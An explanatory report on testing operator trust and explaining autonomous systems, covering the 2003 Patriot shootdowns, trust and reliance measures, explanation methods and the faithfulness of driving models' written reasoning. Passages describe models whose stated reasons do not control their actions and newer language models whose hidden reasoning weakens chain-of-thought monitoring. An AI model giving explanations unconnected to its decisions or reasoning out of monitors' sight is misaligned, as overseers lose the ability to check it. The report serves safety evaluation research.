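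An alarm could let the operator ignore the truck until it sounds, but Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even an alarm that tests well can produce many of them. Suppose the truck's hazard alarm sounds for 99% of real hazards and only 1% of safe stretches of road, and that one stretch in a thousand contains a hazard. In 100,000 stretches, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and on 999 of the 99,900 safe stretches. The operator hears about ten false alarms for each real one and will probably start to ignore them, despite the alarm's excellent test results. The designers could have foreseen this by considering how rare hazards are when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

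Disuse can be as deadly as misuse. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley had warned the Army about this kind of accident eleven years earlier.

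Patriot tracks objects in the air with radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the airspace is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

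That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army was delighted with the results, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander recount that Patriot also failed to engage a missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research into automation implied for air defence, and tried without success to persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode. Over the following years, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

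In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

Commanders then wanted a second look at any target before firing again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could select a target but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The system later reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptors carry their own seeker, and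 this one searched for the missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

Over-trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the later F-18 shootdown. By the time Patriot shot down the F-18, commanders had already stopped accepting everything the system reported, which is why the launchers were on standby. But the tactical director could not predict what Patriot would do next.

The Army's training contributed to both accidents. Hawley writes that the Army had told crews to trust the system without question, and its own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews learned enough to qualify for duty but had little practice with ambiguous cases. Razin and Alexander agree about the training, but think the crews could have done more than Hawley does. They write that operators had time to examine the tracks, realise that these weren't missiles,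 and either hold fire or destroy the interceptors in flight. The board likewise recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and has never believed that the crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18. The two accounts could both be right, because a crew trained to accept every track would have had no reason to check them even if they had time.

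Razin and Alexander report that Patriot's testing before the war included a few flight tests in which it intercepted aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in any test. By the 3/*n* rule, even a few hundred error-free simulated paths could not have ruled out a mistake that would recur many times in so many sorties.

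Thin coverage is only part of the answer. According to Hawley, incidents of the same kind had occurred in operational tests after the Gulf War, and the Army didn't act on them. He blames a process in which most serious evaluation happens just before a programme milestone, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) still had to urge officials to stop thinking of testing as a single event.

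After the F-18 was shot down, over-reliance gave way to something like its opposite. The Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

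### Asking operators how much they trust a system

In 2002, the Army could have asked its Patriot crews questions to find out whether they trusted the system too much. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and most studies use some kind of questionnaire. One of the best known, from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as that the system is dependable or that they are wary of it. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements. Some cover the system's performance, and the others cover whether people understand what it does and where its limits are.

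Questionnaires are quick, and researchers can repeat them to see how trust changes. But they can't tell whether a high score reflects over-trust unless they compare it with the machine's performance, because a rating of 6 out of 7 may be right for one truck and far too high for another. TOAST's questions on understanding record only whether people *think* they understand, so an operator who wrongly believes that the truck recognises stop signs by their shape could sincerely give the top rating.

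*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that, at each step, scores a machine's trustworthiness, estimates the person's trust in it and calculates the gap between the two. It issues warnings based on the gap and records whether people accept, reject or query the machine's output. Its first trial had 15 participants spread over three scenarios, so the trial mainly shows that the method can run. A deeper problem is that subtracting one score from the other assumes that both use the same scale, and it isn't obvious which trust rating corresponds to a machine that is right 80% of the time. The warnings may also change the trust that the testbed is meant to measure.

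Another approach is to ask people how often they think the machine is right. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses such estimates as an indirect measure of trust. Researchers can check these estimates against the machine's actual accuracy, but an operator who knows how often a machine is wrong may still not know when it is wrong.

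### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Measures of behaviour avoid some of these problems if researchers record the right behaviour. The simplest measure, how often the operator accepts the machine's recommendations, can be very misleading.

Suppose a system makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Operator A accepts 144 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts a random 82% of each kind. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right one, so the team's score is the number of right recommendations accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected. A's team scores 144 + 20 = 164 out of 200, or 82%. B's team averages 131.2 + 7.2 = 138.4, or about 69%.

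| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 82% | 82% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 20 of 40, or 50% | 82% |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 16 of 160, or 10% | 18% |
| Team score | 82% | 69% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.28 | 0 |

Both operators accept 82% of the recommendations, but only A can tell good ones from bad ones to any extent. B would do better by accepting everything, which would score 80%. Somebody who saw only the acceptance rate might still think B ideal, because B accepts about as often as the system is right.

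The last row measures that ability with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. Discrimination is then:

*d′* = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

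For A this gives 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For B the two shares are equal, so *d′* is zero. *d′* is useful because it separates discrimination from a general willingness to accept. An operator who became more cautious about everything would accept fewer recommendations, both wrong and right, but *d′* could stay the same.

A's 82% is only slightly better than the 80% from accepting everything, but the value of A's effort also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's errors do 20 × 5 + 16 = 116 units of harm, while accepting everything does 40 × 5 = 200.

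Researchers can measure over-reliance only when the system fails. With 40 failures, A's true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A system that was right 99% of the time would give testers two failures in 200 recommendations, so they would need 4,000 recommendations to collect 40 failures. They could plant extra failures in a simulator, but operators who see failures often may stay more alert than they would in service.

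An operator who accepts a recommendation isn't always relying on it, because they may have already reached the same answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of tools for detecting cyberattacks on drones, therefore records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's output. When the person's first answer differs from the AI's, researchers count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right rejected bad advice. Participants also complete a trust questionnaire, so researchers can compare the trust people report with what they do.

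Even a good record of behaviour leaves out the reasons for it. Operator A may have accepted those 20 wrong recommendations out of misplaced trust, or because they had no time to check them.

### Can the operator predict the next failure?

Testers can check operators' understanding more directly by asking them to predict what the machine will do. They might show the truck's operator twenty road scenes, pause each one, and ask whether the truck will stop, swerve or continue, and whether that would be right. A scene with a red tarpaulin would show whether the operator knows what the truck takes for a stop sign.

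If the truck fails in four of the twenty scenes, somebody who always predicts success will score 80% without understanding anything, so testers should count correctly predicted failures and false alarms separately. Testers can only include types of failure they know about, so the test can't show whether operators would anticipate a failure that nobody has discovered. An operator who answers correctly on a paused screen may also still respond wrongly on the road. The Patriot tactical director might well have answered a written question about automatic mode correctly and still forgotten about it when a missile seemed to be on the way.

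### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to work on this problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, and the Center's job was to develop some.

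In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe how an Army laboratory collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering trials. The laboratory wrote a new questionnaire specifically for AI weapons. It also filmed soldiers using real systems in a live exercise, then built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and systems. The virtual version is a promising way around the shortage of failures to study, because researchers can stage failures that would be rare or dangerous in the field, and they know what soldiers did with the real equipment on the same ground.

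In April 2025 the Center published a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine learning. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) lists system trustworthiness and operator trust as the guidebook's two emphases. Another of the Center's reports, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* by Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025), advises development teams on choosing and preparing data. Both documents advise the people who build and test systems. Their guidance may well improve the systems, but only experiments with operators can show whether following it makes operators' trust more accurate.

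### Is trust the wrong target?

Perhaps testers should measure operators' reliance on a system instead of their trust in it, because an operator's attitude does no harm until it affects what the operator does. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people rely on it. If so, the word "trust" adds little to many of these studies.

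The objection seems right about the goal, which is for operators to accept the machine's good decisions and reject its bad ones. A questionnaire score cannot substitute for that. A crew that distrusts a system but uses it well does not need to trust it more.

But testers who recorded only reliance would often learn about a problem too late. In 2003, Patriot's crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles, and the system intercepted all nine. The crews were right to rely on it in those engagements, but their reliance would have looked the same whether they were judging each track or accepting whatever appeared on the screen. Asking them before the war how often Patriot made mistakes, and what kind, might have revealed the difference.

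The remedy also depends on why operators rely on the system. Operators who accept bad recommendations because they think the machine is infallible need to see it fail. But if they accept them because each is supervising five trucks, they need fewer trucks, and teaching them the machine's limits would not help.

Finally, how operators rely on a system during a test is evidence of how they will rely on it under the same conditions, but they will also face different ones. Suppose two operators both stop the truck from driving into a ditch. One knew that its software confuses ditches with tracks when the sun is low, while the other just felt uneasy. Their test results are the same, but the first is much more likely to stop the truck next time.

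## How can a system's decisions be explained, and how can an explanation be checked?

An operator may learn from a colleague or an earlier mistake that the truck confuses ditches with tracks in low sun. With a true explanation of the truck's decisions, the operator could learn this sooner. Engineers can produce explanations in many ways, but some sound convincing and have little to do with the decision. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually caused the decision.

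A supply truck might turn onto a track past a quarry at a fork where it has always followed the main road. The operator, who can see on the screen that the main road is dry and empty, would want to know why.

The truck's planner gives each route a score in minutes and picks the route with the lower score. The main road takes 12 minutes and the quarry track takes 20. The main road's score also includes any delay that other vehicles have reported, plus 20 minutes multiplied by the chance that water covers the road. On a normal day, the camera software puts that chance at 5%, which adds one minute, so the main road scores 13 and the truck takes it. Today, another vehicle has reported a three-minute delay and the software puts the chance of water at 60%, which adds 12 minutes. The main road now scores 12 + 3 + 12 = 27, which is higher than the track's 20, so the truck takes the track.

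There is no water. The army resurfaced part of the road last week, and the new asphalt is dark and shines in the low sun.

### Which inputs mattered?

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. The main road scored 14 minutes more than on a normal day, with 11 due to the water estimate and 3 to the reported delay. These shares depend on the comparison day. On a rainy day when the software put the chance of water at 50%, the main road would have scored 22 minutes. Compared with that day, water accounts for 2 of the 5 extra minutes and the delay for 3, so the delay looks like the main reason.

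Attribution is easy for the planner because its formula is short. The camera software contains millions of learned numbers, so engineers attribute its 60% estimate to parts of the picture instead. They can cover one patch at a time and record how far the estimate falls, or calculate how sensitive the estimate is to each pixel. They usually draw the result as a heat map, which here would highlight the new asphalt.

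The operator would then know where the software found its evidence, but not what it responded to there. If it responds to dark surfaces, it will also make mistakes with shadows, but if it responds to shine, the operator should expect trouble with steel plates. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave an example of two heat maps that looked almost the same, although one showed the evidence that a photograph contained a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence that it contained a flute.

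### Why the track and not the main road?

In a 2019 review of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller found that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A *contrastive* explanation addresses that alternative. For the truck, it would compare the two routes' scores, 27 and 20, and leave out everything that affects both equally, such as the load.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. The two routes tie when 12 + 3 + 20*p* = 20, where *p* is the estimated chance of water, so the truck would have stayed on the main road if *p* had been below 25%. Without the reported delay, the main road would still have scored 24 and the truck would still have turned. The attribution gives the delay some of the credit even though it made no difference to the choice.

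Many counterfactuals are true at once, so somebody has to decide which changes are worth mentioning. The truck would also have stayed on the main road if the quarry track had taken 28 minutes, but that doesn't help an operator who wants to know what went wrong today.

These explanations are faithful to the planner, but a faithful explanation can make a bad decision look sensible. An operator who can see the dry road would learn from the explanations that the camera software is wrong. If the video link had failed, the same operator might read "60% chance of water" and conclude that the road was flooded.

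### Samples and imitations

Engineers can also describe a system's *policy*, its general way of choosing, by showing people a few well-chosen situations. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects the situations where the system's choice matters most by its own estimates:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

On a straight, empty road the truck's options are about equally good, so the importance is close to zero. At today's fork it is seven minutes. At a level crossing with a train approaching, it is very large. An operator with time for ten video clips would see the crossing and skip hours of straight road. The weakness is that the values come from the system. If the truck's software can't detect that the edge of the quarry track is crumbling, it will rate driving near the edge as highly as driving in the middle, and the summary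 will probably omit that stretch of track.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that engineers train to imitate the system. A tree for the truck might predict a detour whenever the surface ahead is dark and the sun is low. Engineers commonly judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original. Because detours are rare, a tree that never predicts one would still score well, so engineers should measure agreement on the detours separately. Testers should do the same for failures when they score operators' predictions. Even a tree that predicts the detours well may do so for the wrong reason. If all the newly resurfaced roads are near the base, a tree that uses only distance from the base could predict the detours well until the army resurfaces a road somewhere else.

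Sometimes engineers can replace the original system with its surrogate. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that played a version of the video game Pong, then let the tree play instead. Engineers don't need to check whether such a tree is faithful to the network, because the tree itself makes the decisions. But the game supplied a few clear inputs, such as the position of the ball, whereas a truck's camera supplies only pixels.

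### Should the model be readable from the start?

Rudin (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should generally build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. She points out that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the black box in every case would be a complete model and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is right about 90% of decisions, its readers may not know which 10% it gets wrong.

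She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin argues that accuracy often varies little between methods when the inputs are meaningful facts like these. A readable model can even be more accurate, because people can spot mistakes in it and in the data.

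Individual pixels mean little to a person, so for images Rudin recommended networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which lets a person see which example led to the answer. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network could match parts that look nothing alike to a person, and that ordinary image compression could change the matches. People could see which parts the network compared, but not why it rated them as similar.

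The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. The argument is strong when the evidence comes from conditions similar to those in which the system will be used. It is weaker for an autonomous truck on a road unlike any in its tests, where an explanation might be the only warning that the earlier results don't apply.

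Large networks may also be less opaque than Rudin assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata compared an early image network with versions that use more modern designs. Almost none of the neurons in the early network's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100% were in the modern versions. Cammarata calls the wider theory a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to explain why thousands of them together produced a 60% chance of water.

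Rudin's advice is easy to follow for the truck's planner. Anybody can trace the detour to the 60% estimate by hand, but even that would be difficult if the planner were a neural network.

### Recording each step

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends *cognitive instrumentation*: recording tools inside the system that log what it perceived, inferred and intended. The log is mainly for testers, who can compare it with what was really there:

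| Step | What the truck recorded | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Dark, shiny strip across the road; camera working normally | Dark, shiny strip of new asphalt |
| Orient | 60% chance of water | Dry road |
| Decide | Main road 27 minutes, quarry track 20 | Main road about 15 minutes, including the delay |
| Act | Turn onto the quarry track | The truck turned as commanded |

Without the log, testers would know only that the truck turned, and could not tell that the camera worked, that the planner calculated correctly, and that the error arose when the software interpreted the picture.

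Soon after the Tempe crash, before investigators had published the car's data, Sparrow and colleagues could only list possible causes. The software might have mistaken the woman for a plastic bag, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the braking to the operator. Each cause would need a different repair. The NTSB later used the car's recorded data to establish what had happened.

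Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish incorrect information from missing information. A vehicle with no data on temperature or recent weather may brake badly on ice even if everything it has recorded is true. Testers who see only the bad braking might spend months improving an algorithm when the vehicle needs another sensor. A log can help them find such gaps, but only if engineers can translate it into terms people understand, because the machine may represent the world very differently from the way a person does.

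Cognitive instrumentation is expensive and can produce more data than testers can handle. The Department of Defense also accepts that the instrumentation may not make a system understandable, "especially for AI components", and that testers may still need other explanation tools. The truck's log, for example, would contain the 60% estimate but not the reason asphalt produced it.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

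Some newer driving systems seem to give the missing reason in plain English. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and produces text and a path for the vehicle. If the truck used one, it might output "Leaving the main road because water covers it" and then turn.

Whether a truck's written explanation of a turn has anything to do with the turn depends partly on the model's design. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some models in which the text and the path come from the same visual features, but the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. One practical reason for this design is that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. If engineers deleted the explanation in such a model, the truck would take the same path.

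Better driving doesn't show that a model's written reasoning explains its decisions, either. The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) drafts a plan, writes out what might be wrong with it and revises it before acting. This improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6% and its safety measures by 20.5%. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. By these definitions, the reasoning in *Counterfactual VLA* would be functional but may not be faithful. Practice in writing out reasons could improve a model's driving by improving the visual features it learns, even if the text has no effect on any particular decision.

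The models may not be good at identifying causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. In one scene, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands at the kerb and another car is parked on the shoulder. The car proceeds because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the thirteen did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general models they were built on.

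Chembu and colleagues also asked models to predict the path the car would take if something in the scene were different. Models that answered the questions well were no better at these predictions than the others. The right answers depend partly on judgement, since a language model drafted the causal diagrams behind them and human reviewers corrected 46% of the usable drafts. But disagreement over difficult cases seems unlikely to explain scores below chance.

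### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can try to interpret a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while it works, instead of relying on the reasons it writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with language models from the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scored higher the closer the rebuilt activation was to the original.

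They scored the tool by the share of the variation between activations that its rebuilt versions captured. A tool that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool can score well and still make false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it might describe a specific king the text never mentions. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. Claims that the tool repeated for several neighbouring words were also more reliable.

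Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified real causes. When a model was about to write the second line of a couplet, the tool's description indicated that the line would end in "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added those to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted the mouse. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although it missed or garbled enough that the other half of the attempts failed.

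The tool has also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of one model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that it was treating the users as native Russian speakers. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it by finding training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

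*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a tool that writes example passages that strongly produce a chosen pattern of activity, rather than a description of the pattern. Researchers can check the passages by running the original model on them, which they can't do with a description. But people have to work out for themselves what the passages have in common.

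This research concerns language models, so its value for vehicles is uncertain. But many driving models contain a language model, and a similar tool might one day show whether the truck's software represents the asphalt as "wet" or just "dark".

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers see these tools as of December. The team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It thinks translation into text is tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) reported a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

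Lindsey considers the problem urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same concern could apply to driving.

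### Scrambling the model

If a heat map explains what the truck's camera software has learned, it should change when engineers destroy that learning. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned numbers in image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the heat maps before and after. Some methods passed this test, including simple maps of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced much the same maps after the researchers had scrambled the upper layers. Those maps looked reasonable because they largely traced edges in the picture.

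Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several techniques besides heat maps can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found "activity" related to the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

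The same can happen with the truck. If engineers search 1,000 neurons that have nothing to do with water for ones that seem to respond to it, and accept any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect to find about 50. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and to test them against specific alternatives, such as a random network. An explanation that fails this comparison is worthless, but passing doesn't prove it correct.

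### Changing the stated cause

A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. Testers could scatter sand over the new asphalt to remove the shine and send the truck down the road again at the same time of day. If the truck stays on the main road, the shine probably mattered. Because sand changes more about the road than its shine, they should also try sand of a different colour.

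Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied this idea to four driving models. They kept the camera images the same and edited the model's written reasoning before it produced a path. For example, they changed a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian into one saying that the way was clear. A model might react to any change in wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

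effect of meaning = change in path after the altered reason − change in path after the paraphrase

If reversing the reason moved the path by 50 centimetres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 40, the change in meaning would account for only 10 centimetres. For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. In all four models, changes in meaning had small effects relative to blanking out the cameras.

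Manalu and colleagues also edited the images for three of the models. They removed a total of 425 objects that the models had named in their reasoning, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, and then let each model write new reasoning and choose a new path. If the reasoning changes but the path does not, the reasoning follows the scene without controlling the vehicle. Overall, they found that the models' reasoning was only weakly connected to their driving.

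Such results need careful reading because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If a car has both a pedestrian and a red light as sufficient reasons to stop, removing the pedestrian would change nothing, even if the model had correctly named the pedestrian as a cause. Similarly, the truck would have taken its detour even without the reported delay.

If a tester edits the written reasoning to say that the road is clear when the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still rely on its cameras. A model that ignores the edit is behaving safely, but its written reasoning is then a poor guide to what controls it. If developers make the car's path depend more on the text, mistakes in the text will also become more dangerous.

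Another research group reached a partly different conclusion using VLADriveBench, a benchmark cited in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). The group tested three models in a driving simulator and found that written reasoning influenced the actions of one, Alpamayo 1.5, but not those of another, ORION. Manalu and colleagues tested both and found weak effects. The results agree for ORION, and its design may explain them, since its planner works from an internal signal instead of the written text. For Alpamayo 1.5, both findings could be true if the text does affect the model's actions, but much less than losing the cameras does.

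### Comparing the words with the path

The easiest way to check a vehicle's written explanation is to compare it with what the vehicle does. A program can classify both the text and the path as speeding up, slowing down or holding speed, and flag any disagreement. It can do this while the vehicle is driving, as *Drive the Thoughts* proposes.

A mismatch between a system's explanation and its action proves that something is wrong, but a match is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, because many reasons fit the same action. For example, if a truck turns off the main road, "because of water" and "because of a delay" both match the turn, even if only the water was enough to cause it. An explanation that a model writes after choosing its path could match every time and still give the wrong reason.

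Developers can also train models to act more faithfully on their stated reasoning. Gammelli and Pavone trained a driving model that was 4% more faithful than with the best existing method for aligning reasoning with action, and 18% more faithful than with training that rewarded only accurate paths. It still drove competitively. Developers who train for one measure of faithfulness should test with a different one, because a model can learn to write text that scores well without relying more on that text.

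## Do explanations and status displays help operators rely on a system correctly?

Suppose the supply truck turns onto the quarry track again, and this time the operator's screen shows the actual reason, a 60% chance of water on the main road. The operator might check the video, see a dry road and overrule the truck, or they might feel reassured by seeing a reason and let the truck continue. Researchers have run many experiments on which of these people tend to do, and the answer depends heavily on what the screen shows and what else the person knows.

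### The case for showing operators more

Officials often approve a system on the assumption that a person will step in when something untested happens. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, point out that civil aviation relies heavily on the remote pilot to do this. They argue that testers should therefore check, as part of verifying the system, whether operators can see what they need to.

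Under their checklist, a designer should be able to trace the system's behaviour to its code, while a user should be able to see why the system might make an error, how its abilities change with its surroundings, and how it divides the work with the user. This information can be very simple. For example, a satnav that reports a lost satellite signal gives the driver a good reason to stop following its directions.

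Nobody can correct a mistake they can't see, so the argument is strong as far as it goes. It leaves open how much to show. The most widely tested answer is a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews and extends. It divides the information into three levels, which correspond to what a person needs in order to perceive a situation, comprehend it and project what will happen next:

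| Level | What the display covers | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | Turning onto the quarry track, bound for the second base |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Main road 27 minutes, track 20; 60% chance of water on the main road |
| 3 | Predictions, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival in 20 minutes, give or take 5; the track may be soft |

In the extended model, information also flows from the person to the machine. The truck's operator could tell the planner that the main road is dry, and the planner would then score that road at 15 minutes and turn back. The experiments in the review did not test this kind of input, which would let operators use an explanation without taking over the driving.

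### Students, vehicles and a planner that is often wrong

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had college students direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every student used three versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels with uncertainty included. Students completed eight missions with each version. In three of the eight, the planner's recommendation was wrong because the planner lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended.

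A student who always accepted the first plan would have been right in 15 of 24 missions (62.5%). As the display showed more, students were more likely to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and they trusted the planner more. Their response time and workload did not increase.

The study's design helps explain the result, because the students had information the planner lacked and the reasons on the screen let them see what it had left out. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a modified screen and a separate condition for uncertainty. Students again made the best choices when they were shown the most information, but this time they took longer to read it.

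The 2018 review also covers a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, using each of four versions of its display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasons. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores and 10% in trust. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit, perhaps because participants only had to follow what the robot was doing, whereas the students in the planner study had to choose between plans. The experiment did not test whether participants would have overruled the robot at the right moment.

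### One detail too many

Chen, Barnes and colleagues concluded in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that across their studies, people consistently performed better as the software became more transparent. Julia Wright, a co-author, led an experiment with a more complicated result.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people, average age 21, to supervise a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town. Over three half-hour missions, software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants also had to look for threats in the camera feeds and answer questions from a commander, whose messages sometimes showed that a suggestion was wrong. The experimenters randomly split participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only the suggestion. The second also saw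 a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The third saw all of this and the age of the information, such as one hour.

| What the group saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Trust score, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

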